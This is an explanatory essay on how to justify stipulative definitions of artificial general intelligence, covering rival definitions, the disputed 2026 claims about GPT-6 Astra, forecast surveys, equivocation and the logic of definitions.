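# How to justify a stipulative definition of artificial general intelligence

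## What is a stipulative definition, and which definitions of AGI compete?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with abilities about as broad as a human's, unlike a program that only plays chess or only recognises faces. Several companies say they are trying to build it, and in September 2026 OpenAI said that it may have arrived or be close, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. People who agree on everything a system can do may still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they mean different things by the term. Most of the competing definitions are stipulative, which means that someone writing a company charter or a research paper has declared what "AGI" will mean in it.

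### Lexical, stipulative and operational definitions

A lexical definition reports how people use a word, so it can be wrong. For example, the philosopher Norman Swartz (1997) notes in *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings* that the 1974 edition of a leading American dictionary defined "masseur" as a man who practises massage and physiotherapy. The entry was mistaken because many masseurs do no physiotherapy.

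A stipulative definition assigns a word a meaning for a given discussion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), it involves no commitment that this meaning agrees with any earlier uses. For example, a bus company might stipulate on its fare table that "child" means a passenger under sixteen. An eighty-year-old woman who calls her fifty-year-old son her child doesn't refute that definition. A passenger can still criticize the choice of sixteen as a silly cutoff for bus fares, but the company's statement about its own fares remains true.

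Stipulating a meaning for a familiar word is risky. Swartz observes that authors who announce a restricted meaning for a word such as "democracy" often return to the ordinary one within a few pages, without noticing. The same mistake is easy to make with "artificial general intelligence", because "general" and "intelligence" had both been in use long before anyone combined them.

An operational definition ties a word to a procedure. A meteorologist may call the air hazy when nothing is visible a mile away, which anyone can check with a landmark at that distance. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who made the idea famous in 1927, held a strict version in which each procedure defines a separate property, so length measured by ruler and length measured by sonar are different properties. People who want an "operational definition of AGI" usually want a procedure for deciding whether a system meets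 a definition they have already given in other words. This looser notion is more clearly called an operationalisation.

These kinds overlap. The meteorologist's rule is both operational and stipulative, and a mixed kind, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, keeps the central uses of a word and stipulates the rest. The criteria for success also vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a boundary commission, which wants precision when it defines a border, with a lexicographer, who wants accuracy, and a mathematician, who wants a fruitful definition. An AGI definition could serve any of these purposes, and much of the disagreement comes from people who have different purposes in mind.

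### Definition, theory, test and threshold

In the early 1970s the state of Iowa planned to take legal action against anyone who released "objectionable odors" into the air, and its air-pollution commissioners had to work out what the phrase meant. Swartz uses the case to show how a vague term becomes more exact. The case also illustrates four things that people tend to confuse when they discuss AGI.

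A definition gives a term's meaning. An objectionable odour, for example, might be defined as a smell in the open air that people nearby find offensive. A theory explains the thing defined, in this case by using chemistry and physiology to show why pig manure offends people and baking bread doesn't. A test is a way of finding out whether the thing is present. The commissioners' test was to ask at least 30 randomly selected residents. The threshold is the result that counts as a yes, which they set at 30 per cent of those residents, for a smell that lasted more than three hours and occurred more than once in three months. Each of the four can change without the others. Raising 30 per cent to 50 would change only the threshold. The commissioners also planned to send out a jury of state employees whose sense of smell had been tested, which would have been a new test for the same offence.

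For AGI, MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) is a useful early attempt to keep the idea apart from the tests. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Its idea of general intelligence was a capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the ability to get good results in many different areas without waste. It then listed four ways to check for it, in what seemed to be rising order of difficulty:

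- a version of the Turing test, in which a program must convince half the judges that it is human during a 30-minute conversation;
- the coffee test, in which a robot must go into an unfamiliar American house and work out how to make coffee;
- the robot college student test, in which a robot must enrol at a university, take classes as people do and get a degree;
- the employment test of the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, in which programs must be able to do the economically important jobs that people do.

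MIRI called all four "operational definitions", but they are better described as tests, only some of which include a threshold (such as half the judges). To develop the employment test, MIRI proposed a standard list of jobs and a vocational exam for each. Someone would still have to set the pass mark and the length of the list.

Chess shows why the separation matters. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour, though they allowed that there might be some trick to chess as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg. As late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring machines very close to "ultra-intelligence". Chess machines overtook the best human players in the late 1990s but could do almost nothing else. This refuted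 the theory that playing chess well takes general ability, but not anyone's definition of intelligence. Chess could serve as a test of general ability only if that theory was true.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use is from 1997, in a conference paper about war. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, argued that molecular manufacturing and "artificial general intelligence" could set off a new arms race between major powers. The definition he gave, which METR's *AGI* quotes in full, suited that purpose. It covered systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that could take over from human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.)

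The researchers who made the term popular did not know of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, a blog post of August 2011, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title, "Real AI", was bound to annoy other AI researchers, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel gives 2005 as the year of publication, but the book came out at the end of 2006 with a 2007 copyright date. By then a community was forming around the name. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the first workshop took place in Bethesda in 2006 and the first full conference in Memphis in 2008. The computer scientist Pei Wang took charge of a journal.

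None of this gave the term a settled meaning. Goertzel wanted a shared name for researchers who had the same ambition but disagreed about nearly everything else, and he told Muehlhauser that he kept the conferences neutral about how to achieve it. He also conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Legg and a colleague had collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence.

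In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the label "AGI" as a reaction to "narrow" projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard it as a put-down of everyone working on those projects.

The meaning of AGI then changed. Mitchell recalls that once it became clear that robots would keep struggling with objects, people dropped physical skills from the common definitions, and AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Companies adopted the term for their own plans. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean an intelligence well beyond the human level, or a conscious one. He thinks AGI arrived with the first large language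 models. A dictionary would have to list several senses of the term, some of which competent speakers would reject, so no single usage could settle an argument.

### The main rivals

The quickest way to sort the competing definitions is by their unit of achievement, meaning what each of them counts.

- Human-level task performance. METR gives as the common definition a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. For its own briefing it stipulates something more demanding: AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that last months.
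- Economically valuable work. OpenAI's charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions in this family count money directly, and METR lists two, $100 billion in profits and 10 per cent growth in world GDP.
- Levels of performance and generality. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to grade systems instead of drawing one line. Their scale for general systems runs from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, to "superhuman", better than every skilled person, and they grade narrow systems separately.
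- A psychometric profile. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), take the mental abilities that psychologists measure in people and compare a system's scores, ability by ability, with those of a well-educated adult.
- Efficiency of learning new skills. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), counts how well a system picks up tasks that are new to it, given how much practice and built-in knowledge it started with.
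- Goal achievement across environments. Legg and Marcus Hutter, in work of 2007, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Goertzel's formula, which MIRI quotes, is close to theirs but adds that the goals and environments are complex and the computational resources limited.
- Adaptation with limited knowledge and resources. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while knowing too little and having too little time and computing power.

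Chollet, Legg and Hutter, and Wang define intelligence, which comes in degrees. To use their definitions to classify a system as an AGI, somebody has to add a cut-off, or at least say what makes the intelligence general. OpenAI's charter has a rough cut-off in the word "most".

Definitions that use different units can classify the same machine differently. MIRI imagined a "Kludge AI", a combination of the best narrow programs, which would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. Suppose engineers kept adding programs until it could do most paid work without supervision. It would meet the wording of OpenAI's charter, but it might score close to zero on Chollet's measure because it would never have learned anything that its builders had not put in.

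### What a definition leaves open

Even people who agree on the unit have a lot left to decide. For example, the definition "an AGI is an AI that is better than humans at cognitive tasks" uses task performance as its unit but leaves at least six questions unanswered.

A definition that compares AGI with humans could use the median adult, the well-educated adult or the expert as its standard. MIRI also noticed a problem with the employment test, which is that probably no single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs. Beating one person at everything is much easier than beating both an accountant at accounting and a surgeon at diagnosis.

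A definition based on cognitive tasks depends on which tasks count. Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen takes both thought and physical skill, so whoever writes the definition must decide whether it is "cognitive". Task length matters too, since a system may excel at ten-minute tasks but fail at ten-week ones. DeepMind's scheme is more careful than most, but as Scientific American points out, it doesn't specify the tasks or how many of them a system must do to count as general rather than narrow.

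Two more questions are how reliable a system must be to count as AGI and how much it may cost to run. A program that drafts a sound contract nine times in ten and invents a clause the tenth time can do the task in one sense, but no law firm could leave it unsupervised. A program that matches an accountant's work at fifty times the accountant's fee would be a scientific success, but it would have no customers.

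A definition of AGI has to specify how much help the candidate may have. When Google built its driverless car, it first mapped almost every road, ramp and car park in the country in fine detail, which MIRI called a "cheat". Musser notes that today's language models can call on other programs to cover their weak spots. The candidate could be the model alone, the model with its tools, or the model with its tools and a person who checks the work.

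The last question is which aggregation rule to use to turn many results into one verdict. Suppose the chosen human scores 60 on each of three tests and a system scores 95, 90 and 10. The system beats the human on average, with (95 + 90 + 10) / 3 = 65, and on a majority of the tests. But it fails if the rule is "better on every test", because it scores 50 points below the human on the third.

If each of the six questions had just three defensible answers, that sentence would cover 3⁶ = 729 different definitions.

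## How much do claims about AGI change with the definition?

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra. Over the next two weeks, some informed people said it was an AGI, others said it wasn't or only barely was, and others said AGI had already existed for years. Forecasters' dates for AGI, or something close to it, range from 2028 to 2116. Much of this disagreement comes from the definitions, but some comes from how people asked the question.

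### One model, many verdicts

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". He told reporters he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This predicts what other people will accept, so it is compatible with almost any definition. He had been clearer in the spring, when he described AGI roughly as an AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Critics could have checked Astra against that description. R&D World quoted him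 at the time as saying "70 to 80% there".

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Eleven days earlier, on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), he had told investors that AGI was already here "for many tasks" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless". The qualifier "for many tasks" is odd, because the "G" in AGI stands for "general".

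The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, as Roytburg reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). Huang plainly has one, but that doesn't make his claim false. Marcus's complaint about the missing definition is more serious, because without a definition nobody can say what would show that Huang was wrong.

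The AGI Society, the association behind the field's main conference series, complained in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man's statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold. The society therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had already proposed, from Turing's imitation game to the coffee and employment tests. OpenAI reports a score of 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent depending on the software around it. These percentages are hard to compare, and none of the benchmarks has an agreed pass mark for AGI.

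The society also noticed that people might be judging the wrong system. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. Anyone who counts the proof as evidence that Astra is an AGI has gone from judging one model to judging everything OpenAI has built.

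Critics who rejected the claim also had to choose a definition. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a good objection if an AGI must match every human ability, but it doesn't affect the claim that Astra can do most paid work, because employers pay for very little of what eight-year-olds can do.

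In the same Information Age article, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney pointed out that OpenAI has used two definitions. Its charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but the company has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", without saying which humans or at what. She doesn't believe that Astra has reached AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a reason to withhold judgement rather than to answer either "yes" or "no".

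Forrester, a consultancy, had published a definition 13 months earlier. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It also divided AGI into four stages, the lowest of which, "competent" AGI, only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester's analysts think that Astra barely meets this standard, so they announced that AGI is here. But the definition requires software to pursue goals across domains, so a system that works in only one could apparently reach the first stage of AGI without being AGI.

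The economist Basil Halperin used the standard of a well-educated adult and told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

| What an AGI must do | Does Astra qualify? | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Handle an open-ended range of requests through language | Yes, and so did much earlier models | Agüera y Arcas, in Musser |
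| Work in one domain under close supervision | Yes, barely | Forrester |
| Build a billion-dollar company | In theory, but nobody has seen it happen | The analyst Gil Luria, in Roytburg |
| Match a well-educated adult's range of abilities | No | Halperin, in Roytburg |
| Match all human cognitive capabilities | Almost certainly not | Walsh, in Information Age |
| Learn and reason better than people after reading far less | No current system does | The AGI researcher Joscha Bach, in Musser |

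The people in the table disagree on some facts about Astra. But Walsh could accept everything Forrester says about Astra's abilities and still answer "no", and Forrester could accept that an eight-year-old beats Astra at something and still answer "yes".

Critics can also raise the standard in the middle of an argument. Marcus helped to develop the "well-educated adult" definition, but when he answered Huang, he referred to a list of ten tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The two had agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. One task is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adults can do. Forrester seems right to complain that some of the tasks sound more like superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the human level.

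### A billion-dollar app and a proof

Huang didn't define AGI when he made his claim in September, but his earlier claim, in March, was a response to a specific definition. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman proposed defining AGI as an AI that could essentially do Huang's job, by starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. He called the definition perhaps ridiculous and asked whether such an AI was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. "I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI."

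Huang then explained that Fridman had said a billion but hadn't said "forever", so an AI agent could qualify by making a small app that a few billion people used for 50 cents each before it went out of business. He added that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero. Fridman's question contained two definitions of AGI. Huang thinks AGI exists if it means an AI that might get lucky with an app, but not if it means one that can do his job.

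Other definitions in circulation that month, none of which depended on an app going viral, gave different results again. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, compared the claim with a new Google DeepMind framework, under which an AGI must at least match the median person in each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had scored 57 per cent on the psychometric profile of Hendrycks and colleagues. OpenAI was far short of the $100 billion in profits that reportedly defined AGI in its contract with Microsoft.

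By November the claims were about superintelligence. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived, but he did not name the model he meant or give specific evidence (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote a little more carefully that superintelligence "is arriving". Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) explains the term as AI that could outperform the best humans in virtually every field.

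Even if the proof is correct, it is an achievement in one field. To extend the claim to "virtually every field", Wang argued that AI able to solve such a hard problem could soon do AI research by itself and improve its own abilities. That may be true, but it's a prediction about later systems. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. His objection holds if superintelligence includes physical skills. If it covers only mental work done at a desk, a machine could be superintelligent and still unable to drive.

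### Forecasts of nearly the same thing, 69 years apart

Surveys can measure the effect of a definition more cleanly, because the people who run them can put different wordings to similar respondents at the same time. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They assigned people at random to one of two questions, which asked about these events:

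- "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- "Full automation of labour" arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could carry out each of them better and more cheaply than human workers.

In both versions, Grace and colleagues told people to ignore any advantage of simply being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what anyone would adopt. They fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 per cent in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labour. In their survey the year before, the dates were 2060 and 2164. In a newer edition, the first date is 2042.

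The gap of 69 years is not just large but in the wrong direction. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. In symbols, if H is the first event and F is the second, and H implies F, then

P(F by year t) ≥ P(H by year t) for every year t.

Someone who gives H a 50 per cent chance by 2047 has to give F at least the same chance by then, so the difference between the two targets can't explain any of the 69 years. The need for somebody to decide which task to do next doesn't make a job more than a bundle of tasks, because deciding that is a task too. Chance differences between the groups are also unlikely to explain so large a gap, because respondents were assigned at random and the survey was large.

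The remaining possible explanation is the framing. People who got the labour question first estimated dates for particular occupations, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and named one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about such a difficult case may well have led them to give a later date for all jobs. The phrase "every task" is more abstract and doesn't bring a difficult example to mind. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They did find another framing effect. People give later dates when asked how likely an event is by a certain year than when asked in which year it will reach a certain likelihood. The researchers used both formats and combined the answers.

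Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of volunteers, has two AGI questions whose targets really are different. Its "weakly general AI" is a single system that can

- pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot competition;
- score at least 90 per cent on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to;
- do as well as the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
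- learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

The "first general AI system" must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio, answer questions in many academic subjects, solve interview-level programming problems, and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. As of 26 July 2026, the Metaculus forecasts were August 2028 for the weak system and October 2032 for this stronger one.

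Similar numbers of people had answered the two questions (roughly 1,800 and 1,900), on the same site and in the same format, so most of this four-year gap probably reflects the different targets, above all the robot. The earlier date is still a poor guide to when machines will have the abilities on the weak list. A model trained on most of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, so it would fail that condition however good its maths was. Forecasters also have to predict when somebody will build a suitable system and run the tests.

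*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a later date still. It defines AGI as a system that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its panel gave a median chance of 80 per cent that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction.

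These dates aren't directly comparable with Metaculus's because they assume arrival before 2100. Suppose one person held the experts' median views, with an 80 per cent chance of arrival before 2100 and, if that happens, a 50 per cent chance of arrival by 2050. Their overall chance of arrival by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 per cent, so their date with even odds would be later than 2050. The condition therefore makes the published date look earlier, while a demanding definition makes it later. Waiting for most panellists to agree probably adds some years as well.

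The gap of about 18 years between the experts' 2050 and Metaculus's 2032 reflects all of this as well as a difference in who answered. The two groups on the institute's panel had the same definition and format, but their forecasts differed by three years. This suggests that the choice of people matters, but perhaps not enough to explain all 18 years. To measure the definition's effect, someone would have to randomly assign the Metaculus and institute definitions within one group of forecasters, as Grace and colleagues did with theirs.

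### From a weak definition to a strong conclusion

People can use several definitions of a word as long as they keep track of which one they are using. They go wrong when they show that a system meets a weak definition and then draw a conclusion that would follow only from a strong one. Forrester's article, for example, ends with the advice "Change The Label, Change Your Plans". Forrester advises managers to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard instead of "frontier model", and to change the topic of their next planning meeting as a result, even though Astra can do exactly the same things under either label.

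A manager who followed the advice might reason like this:

1. Software that works effectively in one domain under close supervision is AGI.
2. GPT-6 Astra works effectively in one domain under close supervision.
3. So AGI exists.
4. Once AGI exists, machines can do most office jobs.
5. So machines can do most office jobs.

Line 1 is a stipulation, so the manager is free to adopt it. Line 2 is a factual claim, and Forrester gives some evidence for it. Line 3 follows from the two before it. Line 4 sounds almost too obvious to question, at least to a reader who remembers that AGI in OpenAI's charter outperforms people at most economically valuable work. But in line 3 the word still has the meaning from line 1. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation, which is using a word in two senses within one argument. The way to catch it is to replace the word with its definition wherever it occurs:

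- Line 3 becomes "Software exists that works effectively in one domain under close supervision."
- Line 4 becomes "Once software exists that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, machines can do most office jobs."

Line 5 no longer follows. To restore it, the manager has to add a bridge premise, an empirical claim that connects the definition Astra meets with the consequence: "If software works effectively in one domain under close supervision, it can also outperform people at most economically valuable work." Once stated, this premise is hard to believe, since a bank can't dismiss its loan officers just because a program handles loans well while a loan officer watches.

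A more modest bridge premise would be that supervised systems of this kind will soon become independent. That could easily be true, and Forrester sensibly asks managers what they would do differently if independent AGI arrived next year. But the evidence for an answer would have to come from how fast systems are improving and how much supervision they still need, and managers could have looked at that evidence without changing the label.

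A prediction of mass automation needs a second premise, because employers may still hire people to do a job that machines can do. Huang himself gave Fridman an example. He said that computer vision became superhuman at reading scans around 2019 or 2020, and that people had predicted the end of radiology, but the number of radiologists grew. He explained that hospitals could study more scans and treat more patients, and that reading scans is only one task within the job of diagnosing disease. "Superhuman" is Huang's own assessment and radiology is only one profession, so the example doesn't show that other jobs are safe.

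In the comments of the blog Astral Codex Ten, readers argued over a prediction with separate probabilities for AI being able to do jobs and actually doing them. AGI meant AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and it had a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027. As one commenter summarised the prediction, there was a separate 50 per cent chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI. The commenter thought that anybody who believed this should be willing to bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028, since half of all jobs over ten years is 5 per cent a year. But this leaves out the second probability. The chance of AGI by 2027 followed by automation on that scale within a decade is 0.25 × 0.5, or one in eight. Even then, the losses might not be an even 5 per cent a year, because companies might adopt the technology slowly at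 first.

Financial markets offer some evidence about whether investors believe the whole chain. Halperin argues that if people expected AI to raise economic growth a lot, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Growth of 10 per cent would mean real rates near 10 per cent. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little to them. Investors may be wrong. They may also think, without contradiction, that Astra is an AGI by some weak definition and that it will do little for growth.

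It is the same mistake to conclude that there is nothing to worry about because a system fails a strong definition. Astra may never write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, but OpenAI placed it at the "critical" level of its cybersecurity scale. Axios explains that this means it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI limited access to those capabilities to a small group of trusted testers without having to settle whether Astra was an AGI.

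Huang also argued without the label on the August earnings call. When an analyst asked how AGI and self-improving AI would affect demand for Nvidia's chips, he said that demand would grow faster because companies would run enormous numbers of AI agents around the clock. That may be too optimistic, but investors can check the mechanism, and the argument works equally well whether or not anybody calls the agents AGI.

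A stronger definition doesn't remove the need for evidence either. If "AGI" means software that has already replaced most office workers, then mass automation follows from the definition, but no benchmark score could show that AGI has arrived. If it means Forrester's first stage, its arrival is fairly easy to show, but nearly all of the argument about jobs still has to be made. An argument from Astra's test results to mass automation needs just as much evidence under either definition.

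## If a stipulation cannot be false, what is there to argue about?

A critic who tells Forrester "that isn't what AGI is" seems to have made an elementary mistake. Forrester said what it would mean by the term, as it was free to do, and anyone who dislikes its definition can choose another. If that is right, many of the quarrels about Astra were a waste of time, and so is any attempt to justify one definition over another.

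There is a good case that a stipulation leaves nothing to argue about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Raimexes are then rational by definition, and no study of them could show otherwise. The logician Gottlob Frege thought that mathematics should use only stipulative definitions. Even a strange stipulation does no harm as long as readers know about it. Someone who defines "AGI" as a machine that can beat the world chess champion can truthfully say that AGI arrived in 1997. Readers who substitute the definition for the word will learn only that Deep Blue beat the champion that year.

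But this defence works only if readers can replace the term with its definition, and if introducing the term adds no further claims. Logicians call these conditions eliminability and conservativeness.

### Two conditions on a definition

Eliminability requires that every sentence containing the defined term have an equivalent sentence without it. Suppose an AGI is a system that scores at least as high as the median adult on each of 100 listed tests. Then "Google will have an AGI by 2028" becomes "By 2028 Google will have a system that scores at least as high as the median adult on each of these tests". The forecast may be wrong, but its meaning is clear.

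Definitions with gaps fail this condition. Suppose someone stipulates that a system with the same tools as an office worker is an AGI if and only if it does the job as well as the worker. We then can't rewrite "This chatbot is an AGI" without the term "AGI" when the chatbot has no tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same problem with division, where the usual definition gives no answer for 0/0. Mathematicians can either bar the expression or stipulate a value for it, such as 0. Likewise, someone defining AGI could bar the term from sentences about systems without tools, or stipulate that no such system is an AGI. The second option makes "Every AGI has tools" true by stipulation, but a careless reader might mistake it for a discovery about intelligence.

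The other condition is conservativeness, which means that a definition alone must not let anyone prove new facts about the world. We shouldn't be able to learn anything about the moon, for example, by deciding what a word means. More exactly, if a sentence doesn't contain the defined term and can be proved using the definition, it must also be provable without the definition.

A missing detail is enough to break this rule. The encyclopedia gives a small example from arithmetic:

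x is G if and only if x > y and x < 10.

Suppose we define a number x as G if and only if x is greater than y, without saying what y is. If y is 3, then 5 is G, but if y is 7, then 5 isn't G. Taken as a rule for every y, the definition implies that 5 both is and isn't G, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. "An AGI is a system that outscores a human" has the same fault. If a system scores 70, Ann scores 60 and Ben scores 80, the system is an AGI compared with Ann but not compared with Ben. The practical risk is that an author can easily compare the system with Ann in one paragraph and with Ben in the next. A definition that compares machines with people isn't complete until it specifies a reference class, the people who serve as the standard.

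It is harder to spot the problem in a sentence like "AGI is the technology that will transform the economy". Suppose an executive says this at the launch of a model called X, and her company has already told everyone that a system is an AGI if it passes certain exams. Her audience can now reason as follows:

1. A system is an AGI if and only if it passes the exams.
2. A system is an AGI if and only if it will transform the economy.
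3. X has passed the exams.
4. So X is an AGI.
5. So X will transform the economy.

Line 5 is a forecast about jobs and trade that doesn't contain the term "AGI", and the exam results in line 3 don't imply it on their own. Its only support is those results and two definitions. Either definition would be harmless alone. The argument would stop at line 4 if the executive used only the exam definition, and if she used only the economic one, she couldn't call X an AGI until she had evidence that it would transform the economy. Together the definitions imply that whatever passes the exams will transform the economy, which is a bridge premise and needs its own evidence. The executive may never state line 1, because listeners who already have some idea of what an AGI can do will supply it.

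The word "the" causes a further problem. In standard logic, you can introduce a name by a description only if you can first prove that exactly one thing fits the description. When the executive says "the technology that will transform the economy", she assumes that exactly one technology will do this, which is part of her forecast, before she mentions X.

These conditions rule out some bad reasoning, but plenty of silly definitions satisfy both, such as "An AGI is a program that never loses at noughts and crosses". So does the definition in OpenAI's reported agreement with Microsoft, $100 billion in profits, as long as the contract says how to count profits. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, complain that this definition disconnects the term from any claim about what a system can do or how it works. Their complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't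 identify a logical fault in the definition.

### What is left when the word is gone

In a story by the philosopher William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel are, but whether he goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

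The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. His test for such disputes has three steps:

1. Ban the word, along with its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about.
3. If there is one, argue about that. If there isn't, the dispute was verbal.

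When the dispute is about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the banned word with two new ones, one for each party's meaning.

Suppose Nadia says that Astra is an AGI and Tom says it isn't, though they accept all the same test results. Nadia means a system that does as well as an educated adult on most written tests (AGI-1), while Tom means a system that can do most office jobs without supervision (AGI-2). They agree that Astra is an AGI-1 and not an AGI-2. If they also agree about when an AGI-2 will arrive and what each kind of system will do to employment, they have nothing left to argue about. Either could adopt the other's usage without changing any predictions. Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that when a dispute is correctly diagnosed as verbal, the right response is to declare it over.

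But people who agree on every test result may still disagree about what to infer from them. Suppose instead that Nadia calls Astra an AGI because she thinks its scores show that it could take over a payroll clerk's job next month, and Tom denies that it's an AGI because he thinks it couldn't. They can state this disagreement without the word "AGI", and an employer could settle it with a trial. Chalmers offers a way to check that the disagreement about the job is part of the dispute over whether Astra is an AGI. If Nadia and Tom came to agree on whether Astra could do the job, they would also agree on whether to call it an AGI. So this version of the dispute isn't merely verbal.

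They might also disagree about how Astra got its scores. Subasioglu and Subasioglu point out that a test score depends on both the system's ability and whether its training data covered the material, and that outsiders can't separate the two because companies don't publish the data. Nadia may think Astra reasoned its way to the answers, while Tom thinks its training data included similar problems.

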